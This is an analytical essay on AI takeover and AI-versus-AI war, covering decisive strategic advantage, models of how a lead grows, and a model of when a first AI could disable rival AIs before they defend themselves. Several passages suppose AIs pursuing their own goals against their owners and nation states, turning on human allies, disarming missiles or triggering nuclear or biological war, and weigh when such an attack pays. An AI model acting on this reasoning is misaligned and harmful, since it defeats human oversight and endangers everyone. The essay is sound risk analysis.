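# Whether the first dominant AI could end civilisation, and whether people could survive a war between advanced AIs

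## What it means for an AI to be unrivalled, and how the two questions connect

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed human ability in research, engineering, persuasion and military planning. If one AI pulled far ahead of every rival, could it take control of the world and end human civilisation? If no AI gained such a lead and several advanced AIs fought one another, could people survive the war? Which question applies depends on how far ahead the first AI is. War between AIs is possible if the lead is small, but unnecessary if it is so large that nobody can resist.

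### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in every domain that matters for power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts use the word for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters to any argument about superintelligence, because a machine that plans better than the best general would not necessarily plan better than every government, army and laboratory combined.

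Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself, and each round of improvement speeds up the next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his argument that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale takes a fast takeoff to last hours to weeks and a slow one to last months to years. Early writers who expected a fast takeoff often had in mind an explicitly programmed AI, like an old chess engine, which needs no lengthy training between versions. Large language models do need such training, and Pimpale concludes that they point to a slow takeoff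 at best.

The central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the rest of the world has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. By the same reasoning, an AI that could overwhelm present-day armies might fail against a world that already defends itself with AI nearly as good.

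Writers disagree about how complete the domination has to be. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. By that standard, a leader that could not find one of its opponents' missile submarines would not qualify. Pimpale sets a looser standard, under which the leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to advance, and must plausibly be willing to do so. An enforceable treaty with harsh penalties could then give a decisive advantage to the countries that lead a joint AI project, without any fighting. Pimpale adds a test from nuclear strategy. Deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back, so a decisive advantage has to remove the victim's will or means to retaliate, or make the retaliation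 bearable for the attacker.

Pimpale's inclusion of willingness departs from Bostrom, who separated the ability to dominate from the decision to do it. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. The separation is worth keeping because an AI could be able to dominate without choosing to, or the reverse. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a superintelligence might never gain a large enough advantage, and that an AI that pursues objectives would not necessarily seek power over the world, even where power would help.

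The holder of the advantage might use it to build a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is deliberately broad, and could cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers fails to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but left open whether it would be a good one.

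An AI is dominant, or unrivalled, when it holds a decisive strategic advantage and acts on its own goals. Being highly capable is not enough. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not form a single strategic actor, because different parties might control different copies. If a company sells its system to thousands of organisations, the copies serve thousands of different purposes, so no single agent has taken over.

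A future is unipolar if one superintelligence shapes it, and multipolar if several coexist or compete. A multipolar future could still produce a singleton if power later shifts among the AIs or their developers, according to *Scenarios and branch points*.

An AI is aligned if its goals fit the interests of humanity, and misaligned otherwise. An AI can also be aligned with its owner alone. That would protect only the owner, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. States that race for superintelligence usually assume that they will control what they build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) disputes this, arguing that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to use them to win dominance may be fundamentally flawed.

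### Disempowerment, collapse and extinction

"The end of civilisation" can refer to at least three outcomes. Disempowerment means people lose control of their future but go on living. Collapse means organised society breaks down but some people survive. Extinction means everyone dies.

Arguments about dominant AI often move from loss of control to extinction without justifying the step. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, resulting in either extinction or permanent disempowerment. Loss of control by itself establishes only disempowerment. Extinction requires a further argument about the AI's goals and what it would do with people who stand in its way. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas has the same limit. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could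 come to depend on machines in the same way. But gorillas still exist, so the comparison supports the possibility of dependence without showing what the machines would do to us.

It is also easy to confuse the collapse of civilisation with human extinction. Pimpale imagines a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a few who are immune. About 80 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would survive. They would probably have no working states or supply chains, but humanity would be far from extinct.

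An AI could end civilisation without first becoming dominant, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both humanity and its own hardware. It is also conceivable that an AI could become dominant without causing a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2005 paper describes a superintelligent singleton that people would barely notice in daily life, because it would do little more than guarantee security. Showing that an AI could become unrivalled is therefore not enough to show that it would end civilisation.

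### Why the size of the lead matters

Bostrom expected that the first superintelligence might well outclass all others. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, and a takeoff could be completed in that time. According to Grace's summary, even if a second project began its own takeoff before the first had finished, accelerating progress could leave the follower far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already described a similar first-mover effect in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in which the future would depend mainly on the character of whichever mind first crossed some key threshold of intelligence. With advanced nanotechnology, such an AI would not need robot armies. On this picture there would be no real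 war, because one side would be defeated before it realised there was a contest.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), replied that this holds only under certain assumptions about the speed of self-improvement, the distance between competing research teams, and the general level of AI in the surrounding world. An AI that starts to improve itself does not become superintelligent at once, so it may face opponents, possibly including other AIs, before it can predict their behaviour well.

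They also argue that a quick and quiet victory would still be war. Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, they define war by its effect on the opponent's will and existence, whatever the weapons or the number of dead. If an AI silently disarmed every nuclear missile, the nuclear powers would consider it an act of war. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, but it matters in practice because governments that saw such a move coming would respond to it as an attack.

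Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI able to build its own nanotechnology could probably achieve world dominance without killing anyone. A weaker and more hurried AI would have only crude means, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a fairly simple bioweapon. They also expect that a smaller difference in power between an AI and the nation states could mean a more violent conflict. If they are right, the danger to bystanders may peak at a middle level of power, where the leading AI is strong enough to try for control but too weak to gain it without violence.

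This makes a confident expectation conditional on whether an early lead would grow or shrink, which is disputed. It does not refute Bostrom, whose own argument made the gap depend on the speed of takeoff. A war between AIs could also leave one of them unrivalled, and people who survived the war would then face the first question, whether a dominant AI would end civilisation.

### Three kinds of conflict

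Discussions of "AI war" mix conflicts that have different participants. One kind is a war between states, in which people on each side use AI against people on the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) fear that the only state with superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. Leaders who saw this coming might launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong.

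The nearest precedent is the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Pimpale recounts that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. President Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The American lead was probably not decisive in Bostrom's sense. A commenter on Grace's summary noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Still, the episode shows a government choosing not to exploit a large military lead, partly out of horror at the deaths that would follow, and we can't assume that an AI would show the same restraint.

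In a conflict between an AI and humanity, the AI acts on its own goals and people are its opponents. Turchin and Denkenberger list the likely opponents: the AI's owners, who might switch it off; nation states, which hold most of the world's power; and other research teams, which might build a competitor.

In a war between AIs, each side's most dangerous opponent is another AI. Large numbers of people could die without being targeted, if only because the AIs' hardware is located where people live.

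One of these conflicts can easily turn into another. Turchin and Denkenberger expect cooperative military projects to outpace rebellious AIs, because an AI that works with its creators gets their help, but one that rebels early has to fight them while it is still weak. They add that the AI could still turn on its partners once they had conquered the world together. In the discussion beneath Grace's summary, readers argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires of millions with the help of epidemics and many local allies. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, one of which had the AI as its strategic adviser, and the AI would somehow be in charge when the fighting ended. People living through such a war might not be able to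 tell which kind of conflict they were in.

### From Lem's chessboard to Bostrom's chapter

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described this kind of slide in 1959. A character in *The Investigation* reasons that a nuclear arms race must eventually reach the limit of what weapons can do, leaving only the commanders' brains to improve. Human brains cannot improve much, so each superpower builds a strategic computer. A machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each must keep growing. It needs ever more data and control over the economy, and a parliament that stops to debate its requests lets the other side get ahead. The two computers end up facing each other across the ocean, with the Earth as their chessboard and people as the pawns. Lem's character thinks this worse than nuclear ruin and wants an agreement on any terms. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel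 *Colossus* (1966), a similar race ends with one superpower's computer improving itself until it controls the planet, which Muehlhauser (2012) considers a particularly likely scenario. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate, published as a book under both their names, about whether generally intelligent AIs could rapidly improve their own capabilities. Bostrom's 2014 book then gave decisive strategic advantage its own chapter, which asked whether a single project would get to dictate the future. Bostrom was chiefly concerned with one machine gaining a decisive lead, rather than the lasting standoff Lem had imagined.

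### The links in the chain

Everything starts from one question: does the first advanced AI's lead over the second grow or shrink? If it grows, three more follow.

- Could rivals stop the leader in time?
- By what steps could an AI with a large lead take control of the world?
- What would it do with humanity afterwards?

If the lead stays small, the questions are about war.

- Why would two advanced AIs fight when a deal might leave both better off, and does the behaviour of current models offer any guide?
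- How would their war kill people, and how many?
- Under which conditions could humanity survive it?

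## Whether the first AI's lead would grow or shrink

The lag time is the delay between the first developer reaching some level of ability and the second reaching it, which may be a week, a month or a year. The advantage this gives the leader depends on how far it advances during that time.

### What a head start is worth

Algorithms improve, so the same chips do more useful work each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the leader's AI is about 2.4 times as efficient (the square root of six). The follower could cancel that advantage by running about 2.4 times as many chips.

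Suppose that AI takes over the research and progress runs ten times as fast for both developers. Six months then bring what used to be five years of progress, so a six-month lead becomes a gap of six to the fifth power, or about 7,800 times. Nobody could close that gap by buying chips. Even a one-month lead would mean a gap of about 4.5 times, nearly twice what a six-month lead meant before. In general the gap is g^(s × L), where g is the yearly growth factor, s the speed-up and L the lag in years.

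The size of the first AI's lead depends much more on how much progress speeds up than on the exact growth rate. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) uses an estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months. At that pace, a six-month lead would make the first AI's software twice as efficient as its rival's. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would make it about 1,000 times as efficient.

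An AI that is 7,800 times as efficient is not 7,800 times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to illustrate the problem. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance might level off where no such check exists. An AI could therefore be far more efficient than a rival but only modestly better at, say, political judgement.

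### How close the finish might be

If several teams finish at random moments within one year, the average gap between the first two is one year divided by one more than the number of teams. For a thousand teams, Turchin and Denkenberger put the gap at around eight hours, though the average is just under nine. For ten teams, it is about 33 days. Combined with sixfold yearly growth, these gaps give the following leads.

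| Teams finishing within a year | Average gap between first and second | Lead at the present pace | Lead at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | just under 9 hours | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 33 days | 18% | factor of 5 |
| 3 | 3 months | 57% | factor of 88 |

The bottom rows are closer to reality. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that most of their thousand teams would be working on narrow AI, and only a handful of companies compete to build the most capable general models. The finishing times are also not really random. Developers that use similar chips and read the same papers should finish closer together than they would by chance, while large differences in money and computing power should spread them out. If ten teams finished over ten years instead of one year, the average gap between them would be about eleven months.

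Technological races sometimes finish very close. Turchin and Denkenberger give the examples of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed competing papers for the telephone within two hours of each other in 1876, and the Soviet probe Luna 15, which crashed on the Moon during the Apollo 11 mission. They also expect a close race to get closer at the end, because a team that learns that its rival's AI has begun to improve itself may let its own AI do the same before it is ready. Two AIs would then be improving themselves at once, and the outcome would depend on whether the gap between them widened.

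### Why a lead might grow

Bostrom expected the first AI's lead to grow because he thought further improvements would get easier as an AI advanced. The more recent argument depends on AI doing AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires building new factories. Forethought expects developers to automate the software loop first. If that loop were strong enough alone, the leader could extend its lead without new chips or factories.

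Whether the loop is strong enough depends on a tug of war between two effects, which Ord sets out in a standard economic model. Let A be the efficiency of AI. Doubling A gives the developer twice as much AI labour on the same chips. That labour speeds up research, though by less than double because researchers duplicate one another's work. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out. Together these effects give

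rate of change of A = k × A^r,

where r is one, plus an exponent for the benefit of extra researchers, minus an exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find.

For two developers on the same path with a fixed lag, r determines whether the lead grows or shrinks. If r is above one, the growth rate keeps rising, and so does the ratio between leader and follower. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If r is below one, the ratio drifts back towards one. Suppose that doubling the researchers raises output by 41%, an exponent of 0.5. If the exponent for ideas getting harder to find is 0.3, r is 1.2 and the lead grows, but if it is 0.8, r is 0.7 and the lead shrinks. A modest disagreement about how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore reverse the result.

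Ord recounts a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) that shows how quickly the lead could grow. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. A follower starts six months behind. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, after three years and ten and a half months, the follower has completed two, so the leader is eight times as fast. About six weeks later, the leader has completed eight doublings and the follower still only two, so the leader is 64 times as fast.

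The toy model gives infinite speed after four years. Ord objects that every turn of the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and that a finite number of turns, each with a finite gain, cannot add up to infinity. Infinite growth would need generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period. Halving the time at every turn would be fast enough, but cutting it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length would not, because the total time would still grow without limit.

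Ord thinks it much more likely that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI has a lower limit. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. By default, Ord expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while but never to become infinite.

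Ord describes a plausible course in which progress starts as a human-speed exponential, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off near some ceiling. If two developers followed this course with a constant lag between them, the lead would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential, and close near the ceiling, where the follower would arrive one lag time after the leader. The lead could be enormous before it closed, and the leader might use that time to stop the follower from ever reaching the ceiling. The two might also hit different ceilings, since Ord doubts that every explosion must end at the same level of intelligence.

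Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that AI's improvement of AI probably won't set off an explosion, though he does not rule one out. In his paper, he warns that such improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap would widen even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and this is the case in which a six-month lead became a factor of 7,800.

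### Why a lead might shrink

Sceptics first point to diminishing returns. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that intelligence may grow only with the logarithm of the effort put in. If so, a fixed delay gives the leader a smaller and smaller advantage in ability. For example, if a follower starts six months late, then after one year the leader has worked twice as long as the follower, but after six years it has worked only 9% longer. If ability grows with the logarithm of time spent, the leader's advantage after six years is an eighth of what it was after one year.

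*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest criticisms of the intelligence explosion. Thorstad finds too little support for the assumption that self-improving AI would keep up rapid growth. Anyone who expects an explosion has to show that r in Ord's equation stays above one over a wide range, and a few years of fast progress do not show this. Even if Thorstad is right, AI could still speed up research by some constant factor, which would be enough to make a short lead valuable.

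In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) number successive levels of AI ability and observe that people who want to race seem to imagine some level at which the leader dominates everyone one level below. They argue that development may be more continuous, so that a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, coming first matters little unless the leader gets far ahead. A follower whose lag is shorter than Ord's generation time is never more than one model behind, so how much the lag matters depends on how much ability improves with each generation.

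Getting far ahead may be hard because followers can copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that, with diminishing returns to computing power and data, pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up. A follower can also distil the leader's model, which means training its own model on that model's answers. This works only while the leader sells access, so a developer could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal research.

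A rival could still catch up by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Specialists rate the security of AI developers on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to hold off a determined, well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three, and doubt that they could reach four or five within months. A state that stole the weights would momentarily draw level with the leader. If research ran at ten times the present pace and the state stole the weights once a month, it would never fall behind by more than a factor of about 4.5. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

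A developer that steals a more advanced model gains its capabilities but does not necessarily progress any faster afterwards. It still needs enough chips and skill to run the model and improve on it, and with fewer chips than the leader it would immediately start to fall behind again. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. They bring every follower up to a common level, but that level trails the leader by as much as the published models do. Copying is therefore strong evidence against a lead of many years at the present pace, but much weaker evidence against a lead of a few weeks during a rapid acceleration, when a few weeks might be enough to become dominant.

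### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma's report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, combines both sets of forces in one model to examine when a temporary lead in AGI becomes a "decisive economic advantage". This means that the gap between a leading and a following economy reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

There are two economies, or blocs, and AGI in both can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma tracks the gap between them in technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z), in hardware (h) and in other capital (k). Each gap is the leader's level minus the follower's on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The income gap (y) combines them as y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. With a dash for the change per year, three equations drive the model:

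- Technology: x′ = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)
- Use of AI: z′ = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: h′ = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a set number of months. Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes as knowledge spreads and the follower imitates the leader; at −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. The other letters link the gaps to one another. Wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If use outgrows the available hardware, a brake (τ) applies, and the technology benefits only from the use that the hardware can support.

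Once the head start has faded, the gaps in the model either close or grow. With plentiful hardware and quick investment, they close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. This means imitation must erode the leads in technology and AI use faster than those leads reinforce each other. If hardware is scarce, the equivalent condition is that λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is greater than βμ, provided that λ₁ + λ₃ + μ is negative and the brake is stronger than λ₂. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap but does not change whether the gaps close. When investment is slow and hardware is scarce, technology, hardware and capital must be jointly stable, which requires a longer set of similar conditions.

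In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, each λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225 and βρ is 0.08, so the gap grows. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the test are 0.015 and 0.01, so the gap slowly closes. A chip shortage can hold a leader back, but it can also protect the leader if μ is high enough for it to use its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can.

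Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time simulating twenty years and drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. He divided the runs equally among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment. The gap closed in about 21% of runs. In another 28% it was growing but had not become extreme, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after twenty years. In the remaining 51% the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

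A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. The gaps closed in about 20% of runs regardless of the head start. In this model, the feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the length of the head start mostly affects how soon the lead becomes extreme.

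The 51% depends mainly on λ₁, which Sytsma drew evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it should not be read as the probability of dominance. A positive λ₁ means that a technological lead is self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion, and within Sytsma's ranges it always makes the gaps diverge. Five in eight draws are positive, so most of the divergence follows from the choice of range. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. By my count, that is roughly three-quarters of all runs with a positive value, compared with one in eighteen runs with a negative value. The model shows what an assumption about self-improvement implies for dominance, but it provides no evidence for choosing that assumption.

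The upper limit of 0.50 rests on three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap after rivals imitate the leader. Each guess could easily be off by a factor of two.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap. He took the runs that ended in one, went back to the point when the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and changed the values from there on. "Full-stack denial" means measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and on the supplies needed to expand capacity. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the twenty years.

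| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column rests on only about eighty runs, but its results differ sharply from the others. When technology is self-reinforcing, a follower that waits until it is five times poorer has almost no chance, and strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. Acting earlier raises the success rate of strong denial to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology better than the others, where a stronger policy raised the success rate from 30% to 93% with no change in timing.

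Sytsma's model leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so the leader is a bloc of people whose AI does as they intend. He also separates economic superiority from the power to coerce anyone. The model therefore addresses how large a gap could open between two AI-driven economies, but doesn't cover an AI that pursues its own goals. The lead also grows more slowly than in the takeoff Bostrom imagined, which might be over before a rival a few months behind could catch up. In the model, runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap.

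### The measured gaps in late 2026

Leads among released AI models have become short. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points amounted to about four months of progress. Anthropic released the model on November 9, and by November 17 Epoch found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI did not do four months of research in eight days, so its model must have been nearly finished when Anthropic's came out. The gap between released models depends partly on when each company releases, so it can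 overstate or understate the underlying lag.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis, which uses a different index, recorded a similar jump. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google's new model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Google's next-best model stood at 41, so one release had closed a 12-point gap. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months, which is a small gap in efficiency at the present pace of progress but would be a very large one at ten times that pace.

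Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported at the time that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

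The two accounts need not conflict. AI could contribute a good deal to each new model while slow steps, such as long training runs, keep the overall pace about the same. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two. Ord shows that no finite stretch of data on the pace can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, for example, looks like a runaway process but need not be one. He suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

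The gap between developers may be different for unreleased models. The leading developers have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and outsiders cannot compare them. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research would have good reason to keep that AI to itself, both to protect the lead and to use the chips for research instead of customers. Public rankings could then show developers close together while one was increasing its lead.

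## Whether rivals could stop the leader in time

Even an AI with a very large lead gains control only if it acts before its rivals can protect themselves or strike. In a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the contest between AIs. They assume the first powerful AI will want to disable every potential competitor, since a competitor could interfere with its plans. They also assume any later AI will expect this and prepare a defence.

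### The lag-attack-defence model

The simplest version has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI takes, from its creation, to start acting freely on its own goals and become able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) runs here from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
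- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and set up a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any victim that has no defence in place, and fails against any victim that has one. The first AI can attack once TT + AT has passed. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready only after LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore wins if TT + AT is less than LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

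AT < LT + DT.

If the second AI starts 30 days after the first and needs 10 days to build its defence, the first has 40 days to attack. This favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up the whole lag as well as match the attacker's speed.

Takeoff time cancels out, which is surprising because Bostrom expected an accelerating takeoff to leave the follower far weaker than the leader. In the lag-attack-defence model, this difference in strength has no effect because a finished defence always holds.

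Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the takeoff would matter again if strength affected the outcome. In one formula they take from the economics of conflict, the leader's chance of winning is C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival spend on the fight and m is how strongly an advantage counts. If m is one and better software counts as extra computing power, a one-month lead at ten times the present pace of research would give the leader about 4.5 times its rival's effective computing power and an 82% chance of winning. A six-month lead at that pace would give it 7,800 times as much and make victory almost certain.

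### Two ways to put numbers on it

Nobody knows how long these times are, but knowing roughly which are longer than others narrows the answer. The first AI is sure to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because it attacks before the second AI has finished its takeoff. It is also sure to win if defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

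| Order, longest first | Example probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The four certain cases add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first AI can also win when attack time is the longest of the three, provided it is shorter than the other two combined. If defence took exactly half as long as attack, the first AI would also win in the fifth row, and the total would be 0.96.

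The other method treats each time as normally distributed (following a bell curve). In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time with a standard deviation of 3, while attack averages 6 and defence 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first AI has 57 units to spare on average and is almost certain to win. In another example, the lag averages 15, attack 30 and defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The first AI is 12 units too slow on average. The combined standard deviation is about 4.4 (the square root of 9 + 9 + 1), so the first AI wins only if it beats that average by more than about 2.75 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 0.003.

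That tiny figure depends on how confident the forecaster is. If the standard deviations for the lag and attack times were 10 instead of 3, with the same averages, the first AI's chance would be about 20%. The wider distributions seem more reasonable because nobody has ever observed either time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect defence to take longer than attack, because in cybersecurity small efforts tend to help attackers more than defenders. If a system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has found and fixed the flaw that the attacker will use. Greater effort can reverse this, but only if the defender is very thorough. If the defender fixes 99 of the hundred flaws and the attacker finds 50, the attacker still has an even chance of knowing the last one. This evidence comes from hacking, so we can infer little from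 it about attacks that need factories, weapons or soldiers.

### When the AIs can choose

In the simple model the AIs attack and defend automatically, but later in the draft they weigh the odds. If not attacking is worth 0, victory 1 and a failed attack −c, an AI with a probability p of winning gains from attacking when p is greater than (1 − p) × c. With the earlier example's 0.92 probability of winning, it gains from attacking if failure is less than 11.5 times as bad as victory is good. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

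The second AI will almost always defend itself, because otherwise it may be permanently defeated. This assumes that defence takes very few resources. An AI that had to give up most of its other projects to defend itself might risk defeat instead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then drop the assumption that each AI knows whether it is ahead. An AI that might be second has more reason to defend than attack, because its own attack is less likely to succeed and another AI may already be preparing one. Adding more AIs also favours defence, since an attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with an independent 92% chance of beating each rival would have a 66% chance of beating five and a 43% chance of beating ten. The chances would not really be independent, because a method that worked against one AI might work against others built in the same way.

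The following recommendations all assume that several AIs would be safer for people than one. Engineers could find and patch flaws in an AI before its release, giving it a head start on defence. Developers could design AIs to care mainly about the near future, so that they would value ruling alone only slightly more than sharing power. Trade between AIs, or the threat of retaliation, would give an AI more to lose from a failed attack.

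Limiting the AIs' resources could also help the defender, because it slows both attack and defence but leaves the lag unchanged. Suppose attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The defence is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If scarce resources make both tasks take 50% longer, attack takes 150 days, but the defence is ready after 126. If better AI instead halved both times and left the lag at 51 days, the attacker would need 50 days and the defender 76. Faster planning on both sides therefore helps the leader, unless the lag shrinks too. Scarcity does not help the defender if defence already takes longer than attack.

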